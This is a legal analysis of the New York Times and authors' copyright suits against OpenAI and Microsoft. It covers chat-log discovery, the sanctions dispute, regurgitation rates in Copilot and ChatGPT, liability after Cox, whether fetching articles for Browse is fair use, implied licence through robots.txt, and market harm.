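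OpenAI then said it had meant to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones, but the publishers wanted them all. In its December objections, OpenAI said the order to produce them required one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal trial court had ever ordered. It argued that removing names and contact details would still leave much private information, such as someone's finances or immigration status. It also said the Times had successfully resisted producing its own staff's conversations with OpenAI's models.

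Wang ruled that even conversations containing no copied text were relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence by showing what else people use ChatGPT for. Stein agreed in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance. OpenAI lost that argument, but the result helped it because its lowest percentages depend on a sample full of conversations unrelated to news or books. The plaintiffs have the same sample, so their experts could check OpenAI's counts.

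In March, Wang ordered another large production, covering 88 million conversations from before OpenAI introduced the filter that blocks regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). One objection to the 20 million sample is that it might measure how well the filter works and show little about what ChatGPT did without one. The conversations from before the filter could answer that objection.

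Including the older conversations doesn't seem to have changed the results for books much. The authors' expert searched 108 million conversations, the sum of the 20 million and the 88 million, so he probably used both sets. Even if all 31 of his matches came from the older set, its rate would be about 0.000035 percent, half of what OpenAI's expert found in the newer sample. The experts used different methods, which may explain part of the gap. But these figures show no sign that ChatGPT often repeated the authors' books before it had the filter.

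### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for its handling of this evidence. They say OpenAI claimed for two years that it couldn't efficiently search its training data or its conversation records, even though it had already built tools to do so. The tools came from Project Giraffe, which OpenAI began in May 2022 to study regurgitation. By June 2023, according to the News Plaintiffs, the project had collected 78 million conversations and removed identifying details from them. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these and another 10 million, for a total of 88 million. Redactions hide most of what OpenAI searched for and all of what it found.

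The publishers learned much of this from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five sworn statements about how hard the records were to search. Wang ordered him to testify again after finding that he had come unprepared to his first deposition and that objections by OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed it. *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes the Times's lead lawyer as saying that OpenAI "lied to" the court.

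The publishers also say OpenAI damaged the sample of 20 million conversations. They say it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including more than a million they had selected, which it replaced with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample, although the two numbers add up to about 9 percent. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say that version is still harder to search because it hides some of their names and web addresses.

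OpenAI rejects the accusations. It replied that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence and that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It had earlier told Wang that Project Giraffe was designed to answer a different question from the publishers' and that the project's conversations were not a representative sample. It also said in May 2026 that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025. The publishers answer that OpenAI either didn't know it had made them available or had buried them among other files.

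The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample for any purpose, but they want to use it themselves to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to find that the records contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their articles and use of them to ground answers. Grounding means that ChatGPT fetched an article and drew on it to reply. OpenAI could not dispute the finding, and a jury would have to accept it. The publishers also ask for their legal costs.

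Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can exclude evidence or treat a fact as proved when a party disobeys an order to provide evidence. If a party lost electronic records, the judge can assume they were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it intended to keep them from its opponent. Without that intent, the judge can only order measures to repair the harm. Wang's criticisms give the publishers a good argument that OpenAI was obstructive. Proving that it deleted conversations to hide regurgitation would be harder, since many deletions followed users' own privacy choices.

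The missing conversations are also unlikely to explain the low rate of regurgitation. If two million conversations were missing and they repeated articles ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 matches instead of 24, which is still only a little over two per million. The publishers' own experts also found low rates, so a finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation would go well beyond what anyone has measured.

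Their complaint is stronger about articles that ChatGPT fetched from the web. They say the replacements reduced the share of conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles, and none of the 88 million older conversations include this. The sample of 20 million conversations is therefore their main evidence of how often ChatGPT used their articles this way. They say the only other records that include such conversations are those OpenAI produced on 28 May 2026, months after the deadline for gathering facts.

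If the court excluded the sample without making the broader finding, OpenAI would lose the counts of 24 and 14 it relies on. It could still point to its safeguards and its direct tests of the models, but it would find it harder to show that regurgitation in everyday use is too rare to matter. The publishers would then have a better chance of getting that question to a jury. The motion was still pending when the publishers sought summary judgment in September, and OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling on it.

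## Microsoft's Copilot evidence and its share of liability

Microsoft invested in OpenAI, supplied the computers that OpenAI used to train the seven models, and sells products that run on them, including Copilot, but it did not build any of the models. Stein therefore has to decide how much of OpenAI's conduct Microsoft is liable for and whether Copilot infringes. On Copilot, Microsoft relies on its own users' conversations, which are separate from the ChatGPT sample that the publishers want excluded.

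### What the experts found in Copilot's records

Shawn Shan, the authors' expert, searched 8.2 million Copilot conversations for answers that shared 30 words with any of the 212 books. According to Microsoft, he found 24, a rate of 0.00029 percent, and no match for 202 of the books.

Shan also ran the extraction tests on the books, giving the models passages hundreds of words long and trying to make them continue the text. Microsoft contrasts the two results to argue that regurgitation happens in the laboratory but almost never in ordinary use.

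Copilot's rate is still higher than ChatGPT's, at about 2,900 cases per billion conversations, compared with 700 in OpenAI's search for the same books and 290 in the authors' own search of ChatGPT's records. Different methods may explain some of the difference. Copilot can also search the web, so it may have taken some of the 24 passages from a review or a sample chapter rather than the model's memory.

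This evidence matters only indirectly to the authors' case. Microsoft points out that the authors allege nothing in their complaint about how any Microsoft product works or what it produces. The company uses the count to support its argument about training, which is that OpenAI did not train the models to repeat books and that they rarely do.

The figures for news are much larger. In *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that the publishers' expert found 59,545 conversations sharing at least 16 words with news content, about 0.7 percent of the 8.2 million. The Center for Investigative Reporting's expert found 51 instances of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with the center's reporting.

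The 59,545 matches were with articles used to ground Copilot's answers, so they are not evidence that a model memorized anything. A model trained without any Times articles could produce the same result if Copilot fetched a story and quoted a sentence from it. The count is relevant to the publishers' claims over fetching and outputs, which they are pressing only against Microsoft for now, but it does little to help or hurt either side's argument about training.

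Sixteen words is also a low threshold. A long headline could meet it, or a quotation from a mayor, which the newspaper doesn't own. Many of the 59,545 conversations may therefore contain nothing a judge would find infringing. Each of the 51 instances probably matters more, since even Microsoft calls the overlap substantial. But they concern one small publisher and don't show how often Copilot repeated long passages from the Times.

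Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, responded that the evidence shows Microsoft and OpenAI used the paper's journalism to build products that can replace it. That claim is compatible with Microsoft's numbers, since a chatbot could also replace an article by summarizing it.

The records also can't show what a model has stored but never repeated. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* contrasts Microsoft's argument with a July ruling by a Munich court against Suno, an AI music company. The court held that a work memorized in a model's parameters is an infringing copy, however rarely the model reproduces it. That decision is under appeal, and European law has no equivalent of fair use, so the ruling is little help to Stein. Microsoft denies that a finished model contains copies, and says training would be transformative even if it did.

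### How the selection of conversations affects the rates

The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot* quotes the company as saying the conversations it provided were chosen "because they hit on keywords implicating use of News Plaintiffs' websites", so the sample was not random. Microsoft argues that this selection makes the low rate more persuasive, because these conversations were the most likely to contain the publishers' articles.

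For news, selecting conversations by keyword probably raises the match rate well above the average for all Copilot use. If one Copilot conversation in a hundred contained a keyword and the others contained no matches, the same 59,545 conversations would be about 0.007 percent of the total.

But as with ChatGPT, the rate across all conversations may not be the one that matters. The publishers care about people whose questions led to their websites, and Microsoft's sample is closer to that group. For that group, 0.7 percent is more informative than a lower figure that includes unrelated conversations, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet. The sample could still miss some relevant conversations, depending on the keywords. Abu-Fadel does not report who wrote the keyword list.

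Microsoft's argument about the selection doesn't hold for the books. Keywords for news sites would not particularly pick out people asking about *A Game of Thrones*. They might capture conversations about book reviews, which quote novels, but would miss many in which someone simply asked for a chapter. Shan's 0.00029 percent could therefore be too high or too low, and is a weak estimate of how often Copilot repeats books in general.

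### Direct copying

A company infringes directly when it makes the copy itself, a rule lawyers call the volitional conduct requirement. The leading Second Circuit case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button to record a programme made the copy, even though Cablevision owned and ran the machines.

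Microsoft relies on *Cablevision* for the LibGen downloads, saying it neither downloaded the books nor had any part in acquiring them. This is a strong defence, and the authors attribute the downloading to OpenAI in their motion. They also say that OpenAI made the training copies, although they accuse both companies in a heading. If Microsoft only supplied the computers for training, *Cablevision* should help it there too.

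The authors have a better direct claim over the parts of the Bing Index that Microsoft gave OpenAI, because Microsoft made and supplied those copies itself. Microsoft defends that transfer as fair use.

*Cablevision* is also less helpful for Copilot. Cablevision's customers chose which programme to record, whereas a Copilot user asks a question and Microsoft's software selects which web pages to fetch. That makes it harder to argue that the user made the copies, so Microsoft may have to win on fair use or on permission. In its news brief, Microsoft says the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

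### Contributory liability after Cox

A company can also be liable for infringement by someone else. Before 2026, a plaintiff could establish contributory liability by showing that the defendant had induced the infringement, supplied something tailored to it, or known about it and materially contributed. The third ground was the easiest to allege against Microsoft, which had given OpenAI money and computers.

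In April 2025, Stein let the publishers' contributory claims go forward even though the companies' products have many lawful uses. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) lists among his reasons the companies' continuing relationship with their users and the allegation that the products were built on the publishers' work.

The Supreme Court then decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, in which record companies had sued an internet provider over its subscribers' piracy. The Court held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. It is no longer enough to show that the provider knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

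Five days after Stein applied *Cox* to the publishers' claims in August, Microsoft's lawyers asked the publishers and authors to withdraw their remaining contributory claims against the company, according to Microsoft (2026). The Times and the Daily News group did so, but the authors refused.

On 4 September, Microsoft therefore filed a motion for judgment on the pleadings, in addition to its two summary judgment motions. Stein judges it by the same standard as a motion to dismiss. The complaint alleges that Microsoft "materially contributed and facilitated" OpenAI's copying by investing billions of dollars and building a "bespoke" supercomputer, while it knew or had reason to know about the infringement. This theory closely matches the one the Supreme Court rejected.

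The authors told Microsoft that a supercomputer built specially for OpenAI counts as a service tailored to infringement. Microsoft replies that it tailored the machine to training, not to infringement. Under *Cox*, a service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The authors say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained its models on public-domain books or paid for licences. The same supercomputer could have been used for that training, which undermines their argument.

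Inducement doesn't look much more promising. In their summary judgment brief, the authors say Microsoft "encouraged" mass infringement, but Microsoft says neither that word nor "induce" appears in the authors' complaint, and Stein has to decide Microsoft's motion on the complaint. The Authors Guild says in a footnote that the contributory claim depends on disputed facts and isn't suitable for summary judgment, but that doesn't answer Microsoft's argument that the claim fails even if every alleged fact is true.

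Microsoft will probably win on this point. The authors could ask to amend their complaint, but Stein refused a similar request from the Times and the Daily News group, partly because new theories would have required reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent. OpenAI's chronology lists no decision on the motion by the end of October.

*Cox* also reduces the value of some embarrassing evidence about Microsoft. According to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*, documents unsealed in September show that a Microsoft director described the use of news articles to train AI as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Dent (2026) covered the same documents in *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'*. One employee's opinion does not settle whether the copying was lawful. Even if the remark shows that Microsoft knew what OpenAI was doing, knowledge alone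 no longer makes a company contributorily liable. The remark could matter more to the argument about market harm or, if Microsoft loses, to whether its infringement was wilful.

### Vicarious liability

The authors' best remaining way to hold Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's conduct is vicarious liability, which requires that Microsoft had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The authors don't have to prove that Microsoft intended any infringement, so *Cox* does not dispose of this claim.

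The authors base their case for Microsoft's liability on three agreements that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Microsoft provided money and computing power, and OpenAI shared its technology. Redactions hide the terms that allegedly gave Microsoft control.

On supervision, the authors cite *Arista Records v. Usenet.com*, a 2009 decision from Stein's court. It held that a defendant need not have formal power over an infringer who depends on it for direction, and that being able to block the infringer's access to a service is evidence of control. They also cite a 2024 bankruptcy court decision that a company with such a right must use it to the "fullest extent" to avoid liability.

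Microsoft's own account of the partnership helps the authors somewhat. Microsoft says OpenAI had the engineers and could collect the data, but lacked the supercomputers to build and run increasingly complex models. A company that depends on one supplier for computers may have to stop if the supplier objects. But Microsoft could have had that power without having a right to supervise OpenAI's choice of training data. Whether it had that right probably depends on the contracts, and if they are ambiguous, a jury may have to decide.

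The dates also limit the claim. OpenAI's first LibGen downloads, in late 2018, came before the first agreement, so Microsoft could hardly have supervised them under that contract. The authors have a better argument about the later downloads and the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The authors can easily show that Microsoft had a financial interest in OpenAI, since it invested $13 billion under the three agreements and wanted OpenAI's technology to improve its own software and hardware. But they must also connect that interest to the infringement. They cite a Second Circuit case, *EMI v. MP3tunes*, in which infringement attracted customers to a music service. Few people choose Copilot because OpenAI trained a model on a particular novel. The authors would do better to argue that the whole collection of books made the models good enough to sell, although OpenAI and Microsoft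 say that no book contributed much.

In its September brief in the authors' case, Microsoft does not separately contest supervision or financial interest. It relies on fair use, which would be a complete defense because Microsoft can't be vicariously liable for lawful copying. If Stein finds that OpenAI infringed, however, the authors will have a serious argument that Microsoft should share the liability, at least for infringement after the partnership began.

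### The 2026 agreement and the sale of GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on 27 April 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that they dropped revenue share payments and made the licence to OpenAI's intellectual property non-exclusive. The new terms don't help Microsoft much with the seven older models. OpenAI released the last of them in 2024, so what Microsoft could control and stood to gain should be judged under the earlier agreements.

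Microsoft still makes money from OpenAI's models. On 2 or 3 September (The Next Web gives both dates), it began selling access to GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its platform for businesses that build on AI models. Access was limited at first and cost $10 per million input tokens, the pieces of text a customer sends to the model. Astra can read a computer screen and do tasks in approved programs, such as updating records or testing software. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity because it could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

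The sale shows that Microsoft had a direct commercial interest in OpenAI's newest technology the same week it asked Stein to approve the training of the older models. A broad ruling that training is fair use would make that business safer. But GPT-6 Astra is not in the lawsuit, and neither its price nor its abilities show which books OpenAI used for GPT-3, whether Microsoft could have stopped it, or how much Microsoft earned as a result. The Next Web also contrasts Astra's abilities with Microsoft's claim that Copilot rarely repeats books, but the two are compatible, because a model can be very good at testing software without being able to reproduce a novel.

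## How ChatGPT and Copilot fetch and summarize live articles

OpenAI built Browse in early 2023 so that ChatGPT could answer questions about events after its training data ends, and Microsoft's Copilot has a similar feature. Both fetch text from the web and base their answers on it, a method called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. Grounding requires new copies of articles, made for a different purpose than the training copies, so Judge Stein could find that one kind of copying is fair use and the other is not. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has made a similar suggestion, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026).

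### How Browse answers a question

On 26 September 2024, a ChatGPT user asked when Hurricane Helene was expected to make landfall. PPC Land reports that OpenAI reproduced the exchange in its brief. The storm reached Florida late that night, so no model trained beforehand could have answered from its training data.

ChatGPT first turns the question into a search query and adds useful context. In another of OpenAI's examples, "when does MoMA open today" becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". For the hurricane, the query would probably have included the storm's name and the date. ChatGPT sends the query to Bing, which returns links with short snippets of text. It then selects the pages that look relevant and requests their content from the websites.

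Browse picks out a relevant excerpt from each page. The model combines facts from several excerpts into an answer with links to the sources. Users don't see the excerpts, and OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer.

This process involves copying at several points.

| Stage | What the copy contains | Who makes or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone asks | The web page, stored in Bing's index | Microsoft, through its crawler, bingbot |
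| Search results | A short snippet of each page | Microsoft sends it to OpenAI |
| Page request | The content of the page | OpenAI |
| Excerpt | The part of the page relevant to the question | OpenAI |
| Answer | Any of the article's wording that the model repeats | OpenAI, which shows it to the user |

OpenAI says that more than 96 percent of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse were only very short snippets from Bing. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT used these internally to judge whether a page was relevant, without requesting the page from the publisher's website. But the percentage doesn't show how many full pages ChatGPT fetched. If the publishers had counted a million copies, up to 40,000 could still be fetched pages, which matter most because they can contain whole articles.

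### How Copilot differs

Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing* (2023), a paper on the chatbot that later became Copilot, defines a grounded response as one whose statements are supported by its sources. Those sources include web search results and Bing's collection of checked facts. Bing ranks search results largely by relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness. For questions about current events, those criteria favour the kind of page that professional news organizations publish, which supports the publishers' claim that their work is valuable to Copilot.

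OpenAI depends on another company's search engine, but Microsoft runs both the index and the chatbot, so it can have a copy of an article before anyone asks Copilot about it. Microsoft says the publishers could have kept their work out of the chatbot's answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Gives Websites More Control Over Content In Bing Chat*, a website can add a NOCACHE or NOARCHIVE tag to a page's code to limit or block the chatbot's use of the page while keeping it in ordinary Bing results.

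This separation helps Microsoft. Because publishers could avoid Copilot without disappearing from Bing, a failure to opt out is better evidence of their wishes. But Microsoft introduced the tags after it launched the chatbot, so a publisher's failure to use them can't show that it agreed to earlier copying. According to MLex, Microsoft says in its motion that the publishers evidently prefer traditional search engines because they have built their businesses around ranking well in them. That is probably true, but a publisher can prefer search and still object to grounding.

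### Whether fetching an article is fair use

OpenAI describes Browse as a research tool that reads pages, extracts facts and writes something new. The publishers say it delivers the news, as their articles do. This dispute is harder for OpenAI than the one over training, because ChatGPT fetches an article for the information in it, which is also why a person would open it. No particular hurricane story matters much in training, but when someone asks about Hurricane Helene, ChatGPT fetches a story for what it reports about the storm.

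OpenAI relies partly on *International News Service v. Associated Press*, a 1918 Supreme Court decision in which the Court said that copyright does not give anyone ownership of the news itself. International News Service had taken stories from AP's bulletin boards and early newspaper editions and supplied them to its own newspapers. AP still won the case, on a theory of unfair competition. The publishers brought similar "hot news" claims, but Stein dismissed them in April 2025, so the publishers now have to show that grounding violates their copyrights.

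OpenAI also cites *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a Second Circuit decision that binds Stein. Comline sold English summaries of articles from a Japanese business newspaper. The court held that a summary copies nothing protected by copyright if it reports the facts in a different arrangement, with different sentences and phrasing. OpenAI says ChatGPT does this. However, the court found that most of Comline's summaries followed the articles too closely, and it rejected Comline's fair use defence.

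Neither case settles whether OpenAI may copy a whole page to get the facts in it. OpenAI's best precedent for such copying is *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata*, a 2003 decision from the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago. A company that made database software for tax assessors tried to stop another business from getting property data stored in the software. The court said that copying the database would be fair use if there were no other way to extract the facts.

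The software company had not gathered the property data, whereas the publishers paid reporters to gather their facts. This makes the publishers more sympathetic, but it may not help them in court. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that the effort of collecting facts doesn't give anyone a copyright in them. The publishers have a stronger argument if ChatGPT could have found the facts without copying their articles. In the Helene example, forecasts were available from the National Hurricane Center, a government agency.

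The most useful news precedent for the publishers is *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), from Stein's own court. Meltwater scraped articles from the web and sent its customers daily reports on their chosen topics. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *AP Wins Key Copyright Action* (2013), the reports contained each article's headline and lede, the opening that usually gives the main point. Meltwater argued that it was a search engine. Judge Denise Cote rejected its fair use defence, writing that Meltwater republished parts of articles "without adding any commentary or insight" (quoted in Steptoe's *Judge Cote Rules Internet News Aggregator Violates Copyright Laws*).

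Browse adds something by combining sources and answering a specific question. It also doesn't show users the excerpts, while Meltwater sold excerpts to its customers. Those differences are substantial, and Stein doesn't have to follow another trial judge's ruling. But the Meltwater ruling shows that a company can't defend copying news simply by calling its product a search tool. That case would be more like this one if ChatGPT or Copilot often included the opening sentences of articles in their answers.

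The 51 substantial overlaps with the Center for Investigative Reporting's work suggest that Copilot sometimes reproduces more than an article's bare facts. The publishers also list customized versions of ChatGPT, built by outsiders on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". One called "Article Reader" offers to summarize paywalled articles and extract their key points. These names show that some people wanted a way around subscriptions, but not whether the tools worked or how many people used them.

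On market harm, OpenAI cites the Google Books ruling that a sale lost because a snippet supplied a historical fact generally doesn't count against fair use. This argument is strong for OpenAI's example of someone who only wants to know when a hurricane will arrive. It is weaker for someone who wants the reporting in a long investigation, because the answer might keep enough of the article's wording or organization to replace its protected parts as well as its facts.

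Stein could therefore treat the two kinds of copies differently. The Bing snippets look easy to defend if ChatGPT used them only to choose pages. The fetched pages look harder to defend, especially where the answer follows one article closely instead of combining several. A ruling on all of Browse would have to address both the snippets and the fetched pages.

### When a summary infringes

The publishers' claims over fetched pages don't depend on whether ChatGPT's answer also infringes. OpenAI could copy a page unlawfully even if ChatGPT's summary of it is lawful. To show that the summary infringes, a publisher has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the summary is substantially similar to the parts copyright protects.

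Courts usually ask whether an ordinary person would overlook the differences between two works and conclude that one was copied from the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, courts apply a "more discerning" test that compares only the protected parts. A news article usually needs this test because it combines facts, which anyone may repeat, with wording that belongs to the publisher.

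In April 2025, Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* over summaries of its articles. He found that the summaries, mostly bullet points, differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

On 27 October 2025, Stein reached the opposite result on summaries of novels. The authors allege that ChatGPT can accurately summarize their books and outline possible sequels. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss this claim because the complaint contained no examples and because the summaries were like the news summaries he had already approved, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Stein agreed to consider examples the authors submitted in response to the motion.

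Smith notes in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* that Judge Stein's order included two ChatGPT outputs based on George R.R. Martin's work. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar to Martin's books. He was deciding only whether the claim could continue, not whether ChatGPT had infringed.

The two decisions are consistent because a novelist invents events, while a news article reports events that happened independently of it. Hurricane Helene would have reached Florida even if no newspaper had covered it, but Martin made up the events in *A Game of Thrones*. A list of the novel's main events can therefore take his characters and plot even if every sentence is new, whereas a similar list from a news article may contain only facts.

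News publishers can still win claims over some summaries. Stein ruled only on the examples the Center had attached to its complaint, and under *Nihon* a summary that keeps an article's order and much of its phrasing can infringe. A bulleted summary can still infringe if each bullet is a lightly edited sentence from the article. The April ruling will help OpenAI most where ChatGPT has combined several sources, because the summary is then unlikely to follow the structure of any one of them.

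### Whether the publishers consented by not blocking Browse

OpenAI's second defence for the fetched pages is an implied licence, meaning permission inferred from conduct. It says the publishers gave this permission by not blocking Browse when they knew how. OpenAI limits the argument to copies made before each publisher blocked the service. If Stein agreed, OpenAI wouldn't need fair use for the copies the licence covered.

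On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced that Browse would identify itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User" and would obey robots.txt. A publisher could refuse it by adding two lines to that file, one naming the crawler and the other disallowing every page. OpenAI also published the internet addresses its crawlers used, so that websites could set their servers to reject requests from them. Lawyers in the case call this a hard block, which, unlike robots.txt, doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation.

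OpenAI names its crawlers separately by purpose. It added OAI-SearchBot for Browse in 2024, while a separate crawler, GPTBot, collects training data. A publisher could therefore block Browse without also blocking Google or deciding whether to allow training.

The evidence against the Times is fairly strong. Its employees discussed OpenAI's announcement on 1 April 2023, nine days after it was made, but the paper took nearly a year to block ChatGPT-User. It added a hard block in April 2024. The Intercept blocked the crawler in January 2024, and the other publishers' dates are redacted. OpenAI also cites research by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which found that 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

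That survey shows that publishers could block the crawlers and that almost half of the major sites did so within months, so it is hard to infer that publishers generally accepted the copying. But the survey covers OpenAI's crawlers in general, so some of those sites may have been trying to stop training.

On consent, OpenAI relies mainly on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 Nevada trial court decision. Blake Field, a lawyer, had posted his writing online and sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages. The court found that he had given Google an implied licence because he knew a tag would keep the pages out of Google's cache and chose not to use it. But Field had wanted Google to copy his pages and had set up his site to let its crawler in, whereas a newspaper that is slow to change a text file has done much less to invite copying.

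OpenAI also cites *De Forest Radio v. United States* (1927), which has a similar weakness as a precedent. The Supreme Court found that a company had licensed the government to use its patents, but that company had said it would not interfere and had helped the government make the equipment. The Times's silence about Browse is weaker evidence of consent.

In New York, OpenAI also has to address *AP v. Meltwater*, in which Judge Cote rejected the argument that websites had licensed scraping by not using robots.txt to prevent it. She objected that this would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorized use. OpenAI says she wrongly assumed that the file must either admit or block all crawlers, because Meltwater had offered no expert evidence on how it works. OpenAI's separate crawler names address that concern, but not Cote's objection to putting the responsibility on copyright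 owners. Under OpenAI's argument, a publisher would have to watch for every company's announcement of a new crawler and respond in time.

The Second Circuit has also been cautious about implied licences, noting in *SmithKline Beecham v. Watson* (2000) that courts had found them only in narrow circumstances, such as when one person creates a work at another's request and hands it over for that person to copy. OpenAI and the publishers had no such arrangement.

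The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, according to PayAuthors. They say they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that every page of their websites had a copyright notice and a link to those terms. OpenAI's employees could have read the terms, even though a crawler wouldn't. A company that knew of a written objection would have trouble claiming it had inferred consent.

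The lawsuits may also have revoked any implied licence OpenAI had. In *Parker v. Yahoo*, a 2008 decision that OpenAI cites alongside *Field*, a Pennsylvania court recognized that filing a lawsuit could have that effect. The Times sued on 27 December 2023, apparently before it blocked ChatGPT-User. If *Parker* is right, any permission from the Times ended when it sued, even if the block came later.

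According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025), Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign when he dismissed Ziff Davis's claim about the file in December 2025. OpenAI can still argue that publishers consented, because a robots.txt file can express a publisher's wishes without blocking access. But the absence of a robots.txt restriction is ambiguous, since the publisher may not mind crawlers or may not have added one yet.

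The argument also fits poorly with OpenAI's point about Bing snippets. Microsoft built the index that supplied the snippets with its own crawler, so blocking ChatGPT-User would not have removed a publisher's articles from that index. OpenAI might argue that publishers who let Bing crawl their sites also agreed to let it share snippets, but that depends on what they allowed Microsoft to do. The announcement about ChatGPT-User would be relevant mainly to the less than 4 percent of alleged copies that went beyond snippets.

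The publishers allege that Microsoft ran a crawler for OpenAI under the name Project Mango and told its staff to keep it secret, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). An implied licence would be even harder to find for a crawler the publishers didn't know about. But OpenAI makes the consent argument only for Browse, so the allegation doesn't rebut it directly.

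OpenAI will probably need to win on fair use to defeat most of the claims over Browse. Even if Stein accepted that the Times's early delay implied a licence, he would still have to consider what each of the other publishers knew and when it acted. An implied licence also couldn't cover pages ChatGPT fetched after a publisher had blocked it.

### Why the publishers seek judgment only against Microsoft

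The publishers are waiting for a ruling on their sanctions motion before they seek judgment against OpenAI on grounding. If they win that motion, they may not have to prove how ChatGPT used their articles. If they sought judgment first, they would have to rely on records that they say OpenAI damaged. They don't accuse Microsoft of that in the motion, so they have no similar reason to delay seeking judgment on Copilot.

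OpenAI has moved for judgment on Browse anyway, which puts it before Stein. In its opposition to the publishers' motion, OpenAI says they confuse Browse with pretraining when they argue that its models deliver current news, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But OpenAI thereby concedes that ChatGPT can discuss current news because of Browse, and this ability is the similarity to newspapers that the publishers emphasize.

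If Stein denies OpenAI's motion on Browse, the claims over Browse would probably go to trial. Rule 56(f) would let him grant judgment to the publishers even though they haven't asked for it, but he would first have to give OpenAI notice and time to respond. He could still decide the claims over Copilot on the publishers' motion.

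## Whether chatbots cost publishers readers and revenue

The fourth fair use factor concerns how the copying affects the market for the originals. According to MLex, the publishers say in their brief that chatbots "divert users from visiting publishers who created the copied work". The Times says in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* that this costs it income from subscriptions, advertising and affiliate links, which earn a commission when a reader buys something. It also claims lost licence fees, which raise a separate legal question. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT has not taken any readers from the publishers, and that most of the losses they describe would not count under the law anyway.

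### Which lost visits count

Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a lost visit counts as harm only if the chatbot replaced the protected wording. OpenAI cites the new iPhone's battery life, 24 hours and 31 minutes, as one example of a fact nobody owns, though someone had to test the phone to get that number. If ChatGPT gives the number to a shopper who then never opens the review, the publisher may lose an advertising view and a commission, but that loss doesn't count as harm under copyright law. It would count if ChatGPT gave the shopper most of the review's own paragraphs.

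OpenAI relies on two Second Circuit decisions for this distinction. In *NXIVM*, the court said the judge should consider how the use of the plaintiffs' expression affects their market, not the effect of the defendants' work as a whole. In *Google Books*, it added that a few lost sales are not enough, because the copying must have "a meaningful or significant effect" on the original's market or value.

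According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts say ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies people's demand for information. If that is a fair summary, the theory is weak, because the Google Books decision allows a copier to provide information. The Times makes a better argument in its complaint, which says the chatbots' summaries of its articles are much longer and more detailed than a search engine's. A long summary is more likely to keep some of the article's wording or organization. But traffic figures can't separate readers who stayed away because of such a summary from those who only wanted a fact.

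This legal question could make much of the traffic evidence irrelevant. If Stein reads Google Books as OpenAI does, he might rule on the fourth factor without deciding whether the publishers lost any visits.

### Goldfarb's study of ChatGPT users

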